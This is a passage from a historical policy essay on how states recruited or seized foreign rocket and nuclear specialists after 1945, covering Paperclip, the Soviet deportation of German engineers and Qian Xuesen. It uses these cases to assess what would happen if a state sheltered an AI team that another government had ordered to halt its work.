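# States that recruited foreign weapons and rocket scientists, and what their record implies for sheltering AI teams

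## What it would mean for a state to shelter an AI team

A state shelters an AI team when it takes in researchers and engineers whose own government has restricted or stopped their work, and gives them the means to continue it. Since 1945, several states have done something similar with foreign rocket and nuclear specialists. Some hired the specialists and others seized them at the end of a war, while the specialists' home states tried to keep them, win them back or stop their work abroad. This history is the closest available precedent for what would happen if one government ordered its AI developers to stop and another offered them a place to continue.

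A halt order is a government order to stop or suspend the development of certain AI systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one form of halt, an agreement among states to stop dangerous advances in AI capabilities while keeping current, safe applications in use. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. Any state that stayed out could become a refuge for developers the agreement constrained. If one government imposed a halt alone, any other state could become a refuge.

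Companies already bargain over where they operate. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, OpenAI has threatened to relocate if it does not get enough government support. The article *AI regulation* models the wider contest between governments and companies as a game in steps. A government regulates, and companies either comply or arrange their business so that looser rules apply, which is called regulatory arbitrage. The government then tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders, and companies may end up leaving the jurisdiction altogether. Shelter involves a second government, which wants the companies to move there.

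The home state is the state whose law or territory the specialists leave or try to leave. The host state takes them in and puts them to work. A third state is any other state that acts because the work threatens it. If the United States issued a halt order, an American team resumed its work in the United Arab Emirates, and China tried to stop them, the United States would be the home state, the Emirates the host state and China a third state.

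Throughout this history, home states have used two legal instruments, exit bans and export controls. An exit ban forbids a person to leave the country. An export control requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or to pass them to foreign nationals. A host state may recruit or hold specialists whose work it does not need, to keep them from a rival. This practice is known as denial.

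### People, model weights and compute

"AI team" here means only an AI developer's researchers and engineers. To continue their work, they also need model weights and compute. Model weights are the file of numbers that training produces, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run models, and the power and buildings those chips need.

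People who cross a border carry their know-how in their heads. An official can stop a traveller but cannot search her memory. Export controls may make it a crime to pass that knowledge on, but the home state can usually enforce them only against people within its reach.

Model weights are almost as portable. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive or can be sent over a network. Copying the file leaves the original intact, so the home state may lose only its exclusive possession of the model. When a scientist moves to a host state, the home state loses that person's work.

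Computing hardware is the part of an AI team's work that would have to be shipped. Frontier training takes chips in quantities that are hard to hide, and the host state would need to have power supplies and data centres already or build them. The team could instead rent machines over a network, but the state where those machines were located could then switch them off.

Campaigners and researchers disagree about how much of this an American company could move abroad. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, argues in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that companies could respond to a ban on data centres at home by building them in countries such as the UAE or China. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a whole company probably couldn't relocate, because the US executive could use existing export controls to keep large numbers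 of chips in the country and other laws to block the payments that a move requires. The two claims are partly about different things, since building new capacity abroad before a government reacts is easier than moving existing capacity out afterwards.

ControlAI also points to falling training costs, citing a model that may once have cost about $43,000 to train and an equivalent that now costs about $73. Gains of that size would let a host with modest hardware reproduce older models, but would not by themselves bring it level with the leading developers, who benefit from the same gains. If the home state can keep the chips and freeze the money, a host can most plausibly obtain the people, perhaps with a copy of the weights. Researchers who study weapons programmes have long asked how much the people are worth without the equipment and money.

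### Tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words, equations, drawings or computer files, which others can store and copy. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by doing the work and have not fully written down, and perhaps could not. The concept comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell." Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, use the example of riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride could not explain how they do it, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a list of instructions.

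That newspaper article summarised a much longer study, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), in which two sociologists asked whether written information is enough to build an atomic bomb. MacKenzie reprinted the study almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996). Between 1989 and 1991 he and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, most of them from Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, and its Californian rival Livermore. They spoke to both bomb designers and specialists in the computer programs that simulate nuclear explosions. The interviews covered only unclassified matters, so they dealt with how designers work rather than the features of particular weapons.

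The designers at these laboratories said that explicit knowledge was not enough, even with simulation programs of up to a million lines and the fastest computers in the world. One said that the programs accounted for 95 per cent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. The designers counted a prediction as "pretty good" if the measured explosive yield came within 25 per cent of it. For the rest they relied on what they called judgement, a feel for what will work and for which parts of a program to trust. One designer tried to put all of this into a classified textbook and gave up.

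Judgement took a long time to acquire. Interviewees told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a new designer, even one with the right background in physics, needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One put the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s at about fifty; another estimated seventy. With so few designers, a single career can matter a great deal. Fialka's *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How* reported that John Richter could claim 42 warheads when he retired from Los Alamos, at a time when China had built and tested 45 in all.

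The designers had a motive to stress that they were indispensable, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and argued that designers need tests to keep their judgement sharp. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement played a role, and that the computing specialists did not claim their programs were enough, though they might have gained by doing so.

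They also checked the testimony against history. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of whom worked on practical problems such as casting explosives without bubbles or making crucibles for molten plutonium. Livermore, founded in 1952, had access to Los Alamos's documents, yet its first two test devices failed, and the first left its supporting tower standing. This was partly because Livermore had deliberately tried an unfamiliar design.

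The Soviet Union had the plans. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet designers set out to copy it. They still needed four years. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected for the early programmes are these:

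| Programme | Work began | First test | Years | Significant contact with an earlier team | Began by copying a design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

Every later programme took longer than the original, as one would expect if each had to learn the craft afresh. Britain's record, however, complicates the case for recruiting. More than twenty members of the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote, from memory, a manual for duplicating the bomb. Britain still took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents. The returning scientists knew how the weapon worked in principle and what parts it needed, but their knowledge of plutonium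 metallurgy was sketchy and none of them knew how to make the crucibles. Britain also had less to spend on producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes), and other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff.

The table therefore cannot show how many years an experienced recruit saves, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, because all these states had to produce fissile material as well as design a bomb, and they did so with different resources and urgency. The British case does show that individuals bring knowledge of the parts of a project they worked on. In the interviews, designers also described judgement as partly collective, with senior colleagues reviewing every proposal before it went forward. A host would therefore get more from a team that had worked together than from the same number of people hired one by one.

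Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq tried the reverse, buying equipment without the people. It acquired furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and weapons-related software from Western companies and still had no bomb after about fifteen years. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of the delay to a shortage of skilled people, although Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 also closed off one route to fissile material.

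MacKenzie and Spinardi call their evidence suggestive, not conclusive. They note that people in later programmes knew the task was feasible and could draw on skills from civil nuclear power and conventional explosives, and that a state content with a crude weapon might need less judgement. The overseas programmes that had tested a bomb by 1995, when the study appeared, also all seem to have succeeded at the first attempt, which counts against a strong version of the thesis. In the United States, Livermore ran a secret exercise, the Nth Country Experiment, to see whether three young physicists could design a credible bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a design, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts, but the harder problems in the historical programmes had come after the design, in the workshop.

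The most defensible reading comes from the historian Michael Aaron Dennis, whose 2013 article in the CIA's journal, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, argues that a shortage of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a determined programme but brings more early failures, higher costs and delay. His peacetime example is the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator invented by Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley. The group published many papers on it, but other laboratories still often could not build one without hiring one of Lawrence's students. Such an advantage does not last forever. Manufacturers now sell particle accelerators as finished products, and a recruit is worth much less to a host once their skill is built into a machine that anyone can buy.

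Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, accepts that tacit knowledge matters but argues that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for any significant part of their programmes. Instead, she says, they sent their own scientists to foreign laboratories, often under civil energy programmes, and brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads, for instance, trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. If she is right, a host state usually gets foreign know-how from its own returning citizens, and a government that watches only for departing experts will miss the visiting trainees.

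MacKenzie and Spinardi also argued that if nuclear weapons design stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the skill would die with its holders and later builders would have to reinvent the weapon instead of copying it. A halt on AI development could erode the skills of AI teams in the same way, though nobody has measured how fast. A host state that kept one team at work would preserve those skills.

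### The questions and the cases

The same questions apply to each case in this history. Who moved, and why? The reason matters because someone who left for money may return for money, while someone the home state expelled may not. What knowledge and materials did they bring, and what did the host have to supply? The British and Iraqi bomb programmes show how much can depend on what is missing. What did the home state do to prevent or reverse the move, and what did third states do? What did the specialists build, and how long did it take?

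Six of the cases are historical: the German rocket engineers who worked for the United States, the Soviet Union and France after 1945; Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who worked on China's missile programme after the United States removed him from the country; the German engineers in Egypt; the centrifuge experts who spread uranium enrichment; the private German rocket company OTRAG in Zaire and Libya; and the Soviet weapons scientists whom other governments tried to keep from foreign recruiters after 1991. Two concern AI: China's controls on departing specialists, as they affected the company Manus, and Britain's offer to the American developer Anthropic.

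These cases are useful comparisons because the work had strategic value, a few people held much of the skill, and at least one government intervened. They also vary in the ways that matter most here, from forced removal to commercial hiring, and from hosts with large industries to hosts with almost none. They are not a representative sample, because all of them drew attention when specialists moved or a government feared that they would. If Carrigan is right about nuclear programmes, successful recruitment of foreigners is the exception.

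None of the historical cases involved scientists fleeing a halt that a government had imposed for safety reasons. Governments then worried mainly about who would get the weapon. A government that halted AI development because it thought the systems themselves were dangerous would have reason to object wherever the work resumed, even in an allied country.

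## German rocket engineers in the United States, the Soviet Union and France after 1945

In 1944 Germany began firing the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, at London, Antwerp and other cities. It had a range of about 320 kilometres, carried a warhead of about 900 kilograms and flew too fast to intercept. A German army team under the engineer Wernher von Braun had developed it at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. After British bombers attacked Peenemünde in 1943, the Germans moved production to the Mittelwerk, an underground factory near Nordhausen in central Germany, where they forced concentration camp prisoners to build the missiles.

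No other country had a weapon like the V-2 rocket when Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all sent special units into Germany to find the people who could build it, along with experts in aircraft, optics and nuclear physics. The historian Mick estimates in *Serving Two Dictators* that about 3,000 German experts in all these fields went to the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1947. The western Allies took only a few hundred in the same period and relied more on captured documents.

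The United States, the Soviet Union and France each recruited engineers who had worked on German rockets. They offered the engineers different terms and gave them different work, which makes it possible to compare voluntary with forced recruitment.

### Recruitment and denial in the United States

Von Braun and most of his senior colleagues chose to surrender to the Americans. Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* quotes a German rocket engineer as saying that in April 1945 he and his colleagues despised the French, feared the Soviets and doubted that Britain could afford them. In June about 1,000 German engineers and relatives moved west, out of territory that the Red Army was about to occupy. When Soviet officers reached the Mittelwerk, they found it mostly abandoned, its leading staff gone and important documents missing.

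In July 1945 the US military started Project Overcast, a secret programme to bring selected German specialists to the United States. Its stated aim was to shorten the war with Japan (Hagmann, 2023, *Physicists as reparations?*). The army offered contracts of up to a year, and the recruits came without their families. By early 1946 it had about 120 of von Braun's engineers at Fort Bliss, Texas.

Japan had surrendered before most of the German specialists arrived, but the US military wanted to keep them. In September 1946 President Truman approved a larger programme, Paperclip. It raised the ceiling to 1,000 specialists, let their families join them and opened a route to permanent residence. Hagmann counts 642 "alien specialists" who entered the country under Paperclip and related programmes between May 1945 and December 1952. The US National Archives hold case files on 1,704 people, but the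 files also cover later years, and not everyone with a file emigrated.

The recruits had agreed to come, but they entered without valid visas and remained in military custody. Hans Ziegler, an electrical engineer who joined an army laboratory in New Jersey in 1947, worked under an officer who reported regularly on his behaviour, while investigators checked his private letters. In May 1949 the army escorted him across the Canadian border at Niagara Falls so that he could re-enter as a legal immigrant. He became a citizen in 1954 and later the laboratory's chief scientist.

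Truman approved Paperclip on the condition that it admit no one who had been more than a nominal participant in Nazi activities or an active supporter of Nazi militarism. In practice, as Hagmann notes, party membership alone did not disqualify a candidate. In the 1980s the American journalist Linda Hunt published documents showing that the Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency, the military office that ran the programme, had asked for unfavourable security reports to be rewritten. A 1947 report described von Braun as a potential security threat, and its replacement the following year suggested that he might not be one.

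Hunt concluded that officials had brought in Nazis behind the president's back, but the historian John Gimbel rejected this. There is strong evidence that officials rewrote reports, but the claim that they defied the president in doing so is much weaker, since senior policymakers wanted the specialists and had reason not to look closely.

Hagmann distinguishes two motives for the American programmes: exploitation, or using German scientists to catch up in fields where Germany was ahead, and denial, or keeping them from rival powers. He argues that denial became the dominant motive as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Mick considers it equally important from the start, and points out that in 1945 Britain held leading German nuclear physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house, to keep them out of Soviet hands. On either account, denial was a motive before the Cold War had properly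 begun.

Because the United States also wanted to deny scientists to the Soviet Union, it had reason to recruit a wider range of people. A secret American memorandum of 1949 listed Austrian scientists whose return to Austria "should be forestalled at all costs", since Vienna lay in the middle of the Soviet zone. The list included Lise Meitner, Erwin Schrödinger and Wolfgang Pauli, none of whom had worked on German weapons. The US Army also moved 400 scientists and their families from Jena, in the Soviet zone, to Heidenheim, in the American zone. Only a few of them received job offers in the United States.

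Some recruits reached America before they had jobs. Editha Karl-Kroupa, a chemist who specialised in radioactive elements, arrived in June 1953 and stayed at a New York hotel in military custody. Most government laboratories weren't interested in her work or expected delays with her security clearance. The agency wrote to more than 20 large corporations on her behalf, and she began work at Monsanto in January 1954. If the programme had recruited people only for their skills, it would probably have found her a post first.

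The rocket team also had to wait for substantial work. At Fort Bliss, von Braun's engineers helped the army launch captured V-2s from the White Sands range in New Mexico and studied new missiles, for which there was little money. According to Mick, the United States in 1946 wanted to profit from German knowledge but had no missile development programme of its own. Von Braun concentrated on keeping his team together so it would be ready when one began.

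In 1950 the US Army moved its group of German rocket engineers to Redstone Arsenal in Huntsville, Alabama, and the Korean War brought money for missiles. The team's Redstone missile first flew in 1953. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and an American navy rocket exploded on its launch pad that December. A modified Redstone then put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on 31 January 1958.

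Two years later the group transferred to the civilian space agency, NASA, where von Braun oversaw development of the Saturn rockets. American Spacecraft's *Concepts and Origins* lists ten launches of the Saturn I between 1961 and 1965 and five of the larger Saturn IB between 1966 and 1968. In July 1969 the 111-metre Saturn V carried the first astronauts to land on the Moon. Another Peenemünde veteran, Kurt Debus, directed launch operations at Cape Canaveral. The United States had supported these people for more than twelve years before they launched a satellite and nearly twenty-four before the Moon landing.

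### Deportation and isolation in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union began by offering German rocket specialists attractive terms. Boris Chertok, a Soviet engineer who had come to Germany to evaluate its technology, sent recruiters into the American zone to offer them high salaries, food rations and the chance to stay in Germany, which von Braun's group had failed to get from the Americans.

Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the V-2's control system, was one of the few who accepted. Historians have suggested that he had left-wing sympathies and didn't want a minor place on von Braun's team. Chertok thought the main reason was that Gröttrup wanted to stay in Germany, which his wife Irmgard wanted even more.

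Gröttrup settled in Bleicherode, near the Mittelwerk, with a spacious house and a salary of $1,250 a month. He chose his own staff, including the aerodynamicist Albring. Soviet officials told the Germans that their rockets would carry mail or explore space. According to the foreword to Albring's memoir, *Gorodomlya Island*, the Germans received written contracts that allowed them to cancel and stay behind if the work moved to the Soviet Union. By 1946 the Soviet-run complex employed about 7,000 people, who were reconstructing the V-2 and putting it back into production.

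On 13 May 1946 Stalin signed a decree that set up a high-level committee and several research organisations to copy and develop German missiles. Siddiqi's *Documenting the Soviet ICBM Program* calls it the foundational document of the Soviet space programme. The most important of the new organisations was NII-88, an institute near Moscow. The Soviet leadership also secretly decided to move the missile work and the German experts to the Soviet Union by the end of the year, because military production in Germany broke agreements with the other Allies and was becoming hard to hide.

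Ivan Serov, who headed the Soviet secret police in Germany, planned the move as a surprise so that the Germans could not run away. He code-named it Osoaviakhim, after a Soviet aeronautical society. In the early hours of 22 October 1946, about 2,500 security officers and regular troops went to the specialists' homes, woke the households, told them to pack, and put them on 92 trains. When Gröttrup asked when he could return, Dmitry Ustinov, the minister in charge of missile development, joked that he could leave once he could fly around the world in a rocket.

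Estimates of the number of specialists taken that night range from about 2,200 to Mick's figure of 2,300. With their families, they came to almost 7,000 people. Most of the specialists worked in industries other than rocketry, especially aviation. RussianSpaceWeb, a website on the history of Soviet spaceflight, gives the number of rocket specialists as 177, of whom 136 went to NII-88.

*Early History of the Soviet Missile Program (1945-1953)*, a declassified US National Security Agency history that drew on returnees' accounts, estimates that there were between 350 and 400 German missile specialists in the Soviet Union in 1948. This estimate may include people who worked for other ministries. The lower figure from Russian data is better supported for the deportation itself, because those data list the deportees by qualification and employer.

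The Germans helped most in their first year. Ustinov (1951), in his *Memorandum of D. F. Ustinov to L. P. Beria on the Use of German Specialists*, described their work to Lavrenty Beria, who managed the Soviet strategic weapons programmes. They restored the V-2's technical documentation, installed special welding machines from Germany and helped assemble ten missiles from German parts. Ustinov wrote that they also helped considerably with the first Soviet V-2 launches, at Kapustin Yar near Stalingrad, in October and November 1947.

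Soviet engineers then built the R-1, an exact copy of the V-2. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, and Valentin Glushko, the leading engine designer, believed they could improve on the German design without help. Stalin insisted that they copy it first. He had made aircraft designers copy the American B-29 bomber as a quick way to absorb foreign techniques.

Once Soviet engineers could make the V-2, they had little reason to let the Germans into later projects. In August 1946, before the deportation, Ustinov's ministry had already created a branch of NII-88 to employ the Germans but keep them isolated from the main institute. The branch was on Gorodomlya, an island in Lake Seliger about 320 kilometres north-west of Moscow. By mid-1948 most of NII-88's German specialists lived there, behind barbed wire and under armed guard.

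According to Zak's *History of the Gorodomlya Island*, the Germans there earned an average of about 2,900 roubles a month and had a wind tunnel, an electronics laboratory and an engine test stand. Their families grew flowers and built a tennis court, though some shared one room and bread sometimes ran short. Kurt Magnus, one of the scientists, called the place a "Gulag-de-luxe".

Gröttrup's main project was the G-1, known in Soviet documents as the R-10. This successor to the V-2 was meant to have a range of 800 kilometres, about two and a half times the V-2's, and a warhead that separated before re-entry. Soviet reviewers praised the design but never authorised anyone to build it. At the last review, in December 1948, Gröttrup told them that further work was pointless without full-scale development and testing. By then Korolev had approval for his own improved missile, the R-2, which also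 had a detachable warhead.

In April 1949 Ustinov visited the island and asked for a missile that could carry three tonnes over 3,000 kilometres. He did not mention that Korolev's team had the same assignment. Gröttrup's group proposed a slim, cone-shaped missile, the G-4 or R-14, steered by a swivelling engine. Korolev, who normally avoided the Germans, apparently came that October, and the visitors took all the results back to NII-88. The Germans kept receiving questions about the design through 1950, but nobody invited them to work on it. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* describes a similar arrangement for German nuclear specialists, in which Soviet-only groups worked in parallel and seldom shared their own data.

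The engineers' effort declined as it became clear that good work would not get them home. Mick finds that in the first two years many worked hard because they hoped to earn their release. But when they finished a project, they received a bonus and a new target instead. Some on Gorodomlya began to hold back as early as 1947 and 1948, and after 1949 many leading scientists across the German groups refused new responsibilities and stopped suggesting ideas.

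Soviet authorities could punish open resistance. Courts sentenced two German specialists at other sites to twenty-five years in prison as the ringleaders of a half-day strike, although thirteen specialists elsewhere stayed away from work for a week without penalty. Withholding ideas was much harder to punish because, as Mick points out, no one could tell whether a scientist was unwilling or unable to be creative.

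At the end of 1950 Gröttrup refused to lead a new project. Mick describes it as an anti-aircraft system, while Zak describes a short-range missile that burned toxic nitric acid. Zak's version is more likely, because the Soviet government had launched a study of such propellants only days earlier. Both agree that most of the Germans supported Gröttrup. A colleague, Johannes Hoch, agreed to replace him, and four days later the authorities moved Hoch and five supporters to Moscow to develop anti-aircraft missiles. The Germans who had been willing to do the new work got home several years after the rest.

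Ustinov reported to Beria on 15 October 1951 that "long detachment from modern achievements of science and technology" was making the Germans less effective. He wrote that they no longer gave substantial help now that Soviet engineers were creating fundamentally new designs. He didn't mention that his own ministry had imposed the detachment. He also had a decision to justify, since he had begun to wind down the Germans' missile work in April 1950 and the government had decided in September 1951 to repatriate them. Mick's archival research still supports Ustinov's assessment. The specialists' knowledge had become outdated, and the cost of paying and guarding them made ministries eager to be rid of them.

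Mick reports that the Soviet Union made the specialists who knew most about its recent work stay for one to five years after their original projects ended, so that their knowledge would become outdated. Twenty of the least qualified technicians left Gorodomlya in 1951, most of the others followed in June 1952, and Gröttrup left in November 1953. Siddiqi writes that all the Germans had returned by 1953, but the American intelligence history reports that the Soviet Union kept a group of guidance specialists until at least 1956. The later date is better supported, since Smithsonian magazine also describes guidance experts who moved to Moscow when the others left.

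Western intelligence services were ready to question the returnees. Britain ran an interview programme called Dragon Return, and Gröttrup, who had moved to West Germany, wrote a report for the CIA in 1954. The Germans could describe their own designs in detail. But they often did not know what Korolev's engineers were building, because the Soviets had kept them isolated, which wasted their skills but helped protect Soviet secrets.

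Historians disagree about how much the Soviet Union gained. The American intelligence history concludes that, so far as the Germans knew, no Soviet factory produced any of their new designs, but that their help moved the Soviet Union years ahead. Willy Ley, a German-born writer on rocketry and a colleague of von Braun, wrote in 1968 that the Germans had built nothing and introduced no innovations. Chertok saw no German features in the R-7, the missile that launched Sputnik, but Olaf Przybilski, a historian in Dresden, pointed to the resemblance between its tapered shape and Gröttrup's cones.

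This evidence has limits. Ley wrote without access to Soviet archives, Chertok had worked alongside Korolev, and a similar shape doesn't prove copying. Ustinov, who had little reason to exaggerate the Germans' role, told Beria that Soviet designers had used some of the Germans' theoretical and experimental work. The Soviet Union therefore seems to have gained most from help in reproducing the V-2, and less from ideas and test equipment that came out of Gorodomlya. Albring thought that the rocket that launched Sputnik was a genuinely Soviet development, which the Germans had only "supported and helped".

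### The French group at Vernon

France had less money than either superpower and recruited a smaller team. In 1946 the French army opened a missile laboratory at Vernon, in Normandy, and hired perhaps a hundred German engineers, some of whom had worked on the V-2. They came under contract and could leave when it ended. The army planned a larger successor to the V-2 but dropped it in the late 1940s because it was too ambitious for French resources. The Germans turned to a much smaller research rocket, the Véronique, which carried scientific instruments into the upper atmosphere from the early 1950s.

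Some of the group at Vernon left for better-paid work, including several who later went to Egypt, but others made their careers in France. One of them, Karl-Heinz Bringer, developed engines for French rockets over several decades. His work led to the Viking engine, which powered the European launcher Ariane on its first flight in 1979. The group did not quickly produce a long-range missile for France. France, a middle power, could still keep good people by offering steady work, and its own engineers could learn from them, even though the United States could pay far more.

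### Why Germany could not respond

Germany had no government to stop its specialists from being recruited or deported. In June 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France assumed supreme authority over the country, so the states that wanted the specialists also controlled its borders, courts and police. No German authority could impose an exit ban, require a licence for weapons knowledge or lodge an effective diplomatic protest. The Soviet Union presented the deportation as compulsory service towards war reparations, and no German court could test the claim.

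Some Germans objected to the recruitment. In 1947 Werner Kliefoth, a nuclear physicist and mayor of Heidenheim, argued in an article called "Physicists as reparations" that Germany could rebuild dismantled factories but could not replace lost scientists. Germany had no power over its specialists, but it kept some of them through family ties and loyalty. Some declined American offers because they wanted to help rebuild German research, and others went home after a few years. Gröttrup turned down the United States a second time after his release.

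East and West Germany became states only in 1949, after the main recruitment was over. Until then, the occupying powers restrained each other. The US Army evacuated scientists from areas that were due to pass to the Soviet Union, which had the effect of an exit ban imposed by a rival host. The early American and Soviet programmes therefore show how freely hosts act when there are no home-state laws, but not how well such laws work.

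### Does treatment explain the results?

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and used it to launch Sputnik. An official at NATO's European headquarters reportedly complained, "We captured the wrong Germans." After the Moon landing, people more often drew the opposite lesson, that the United States had treated its Germans well and got the Saturn V, while the Soviet Union had imprisoned its Germans and got paper designs.

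There is good evidence that the engineers' treatment affected how hard they worked. Paperclip recruits could bring their families, become citizens and look forward to a career, so success at work improved their lives, whereas for the Germans held on Gorodomlya it prolonged their captivity. Mick traces a decline in effort through Soviet files, as one would expect from people in that position, and finds it in aircraft factories and other workplaces as well as among the rocket engineers.

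But captivity alone does not explain when the German rocket engineers in the Soviet Union lost motivation. Mick judges that in 1946 the rocket researchers in the Soviet zone had better working conditions than those under American or British control, and that Gröttrup had more influence over his work than von Braun did. Gröttrup's leading colleagues bitterly resented their deportation but remained highly motivated just after it. They lost heart when the Soviets would not let them build or test anything. German nuclear specialists also lived under guard, but the CIA judged their contribution considerable.

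The Soviet Union both coerced and isolated its German engineers, and the two did different damage. Coercion gave the engineers a reason to hold back. Isolation would have made them less useful even if they had wanted to help, because a rocket designer learns from failed tests, the factory and other designers' results. A host could also make the mistake of isolating a foreign AI team that came voluntarily. If it feared that the team might spy or return home, it might keep the team away from its best computers and its own researchers, and would lose much of what it had hoped to gain.

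The two groups also started with different people. The Americans had von Braun, most of his senior associates and many of the V-2's documents. Gröttrup had to build a new team, and only a few of the specialists on Gorodomlya had worked at Peenemünde. He told his wife this was an advantage because the new team was free of old habits, and it did produce original designs. But the bomb designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that judgement belongs partly to a team, and if so, starting without an established team was also a handicap.

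Money and native talent explain more of what the hosts achieved than the German recruits do. The Soviet leadership spent heavily on missiles from 1946, when the United States had no comparable programme. Von Braun's group accomplished little at Fort Bliss but a great deal, with many of the same people, after the American government began to pay for large rockets. The Soviet Union also had Korolev and Glushko, who had worked on rockets before the war and regarded the Germans as competitors. It reached orbit first, nearly four years after Gröttrup had gone home. The United States had its own rocket engineers as well, and an American company, not von Braun's team, developed its first intercontinental missile, the Atlas.

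Treatment and isolation therefore explain much of the difference between what the two groups of Germans contributed, but not which host built the best missiles. A host with able engineers of its own could exploit foreign specialists for a year or two, discard them and still succeed, as the Soviet Union did. The United States gained much more from its recruits over time, but it had to give them colleagues, money and authority. Because there was only one group in each country, nobody can say exactly how much each of these contributed.

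### Forced labour and Arthur Rudolph

The host states wanted knowledge from a programme that had killed thousands of prisoners. In the Mittelwerk tunnels, inmates of the Dora concentration camp died of exhaustion or were killed by SS guards. Historians commonly estimate that about 20,000 people died in the whole Dora camp system, several times as many as V-2 attacks killed. The leading rocket engineers regularly visited the tunnels and saw the conditions.

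After the war, von Braun's team denied responsibility for the treatment of the prisoners. Mick cites research showing that Walter Dornberger, who ran the army's rocket programme, and Arthur Rudolph, a leading member of the team, had explicitly asked for prisoners as workers. Both later had careers in the United States.

Soviet ministries were no choosier than American ones about whom they hired. Some Germans at one armaments factory celebrated Hitler's birthday in April 1948, and a Soviet report described one of the openly hostile specialists there as a good worker. Trade union officials complained about such men and tried to re-educate them, but the ministries wanted research results. By hiring these engineers, both countries made it less likely that any court would examine what the engineers had done.

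Rudolph had managed V-2 production at the Mittelwerk. An American interrogator in 1945 thought him a committed Nazi and suggested interning him. Instead he joined von Braun's group at Fort Bliss, became an American citizen and managed the Saturn V programme for NASA, retiring in 1969. In the early 1980s the US Justice Department began to investigate his part in the persecution of the prisoners. To avoid a court case, Rudolph agreed to leave the country and give up his citizenship, and he moved to West Germany in 1984. Prosecutors there investigated him but brought no charges, and West Germany later granted him citizenship.

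## Qian Xuesen's removal from the United States and China's missile programme

Qian Xuesen (1911–2009) was a Chinese aerospace engineer who helped found American rocketry and later led China's early missile programme. American records of the time usually spell his name Tsien Hsue-shen. In 1950 the United States withdrew his security clearance and began proceedings to deport him, but it also barred him from leaving until 1955. Although Qian was a Chinese citizen, the United States counts as the home state in his case because he was leaving its territory, and China counts as the host.

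### From Caltech to detention

Qian arrived in the United States in 1935 on a scholarship. After a master's degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to study under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán. There he joined a group of students nicknamed the "Suicide Squad" because their rocket experiments were so dangerous. In 1943 he and two colleagues drafted the first document to use the name Jet Propulsion Laboratory for the Caltech laboratory that developed missiles for the US Army.

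In 1945 the American military gave Qian the temporary rank of colonel and sent him to Germany to question rocket engineers, including von Braun, as part of the search that led to Operation Paperclip. Von Kármán went too. In *Dr. Tsien of Red China*, a chapter of his memoirs, he recalled interrogating his former teacher at Göttingen alongside Qian, his most brilliant student.

By 1949 Qian held a chair in jet propulsion at Caltech. That year, according to UnHerd's *Why China is winning the weapons race* (2024), he used a blackboard to draw the path of a projectile that would climb into the upper atmosphere and then glide around the curve of the Earth. He was a permanent resident and had reportedly applied for American citizenship, though his wife later denied that he had.

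The army withdrew Qian's security clearance in June 1950. He had attended meetings in Pasadena that investigators believed were held by a Communist Party unit. He refused to testify against their organiser, Sidney Weinbaum, an old friend later convicted of perjury. Nobody proved that Qian had joined the party. Two weeks after losing his clearance, he announced that he would resign from Caltech. By one account, he meant to visit China to settle family matters and then return.

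In August officials seized Qian's baggage after the packing company reported papers marked "Secret" and "Confidential". They ordered him not to leave the country, arrested him in early September and held him for about two weeks, until he posted bail of $15,000. When officials examined the papers, they found nothing classified.

Immigration officials wanted to deport Qian as a communist, while defence officials thought he knew too much to be allowed to move to China. In April 1951 the immigration service declared him deportable but barred him from leaving Los Angeles County without permission. For the next four years FBI agents tapped his telephone, read his mail and followed his family. Caltech's president flew to Washington to argue Qian's case, and the university let Qian keep teaching, though without access to classified research.

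### A wide exit ban

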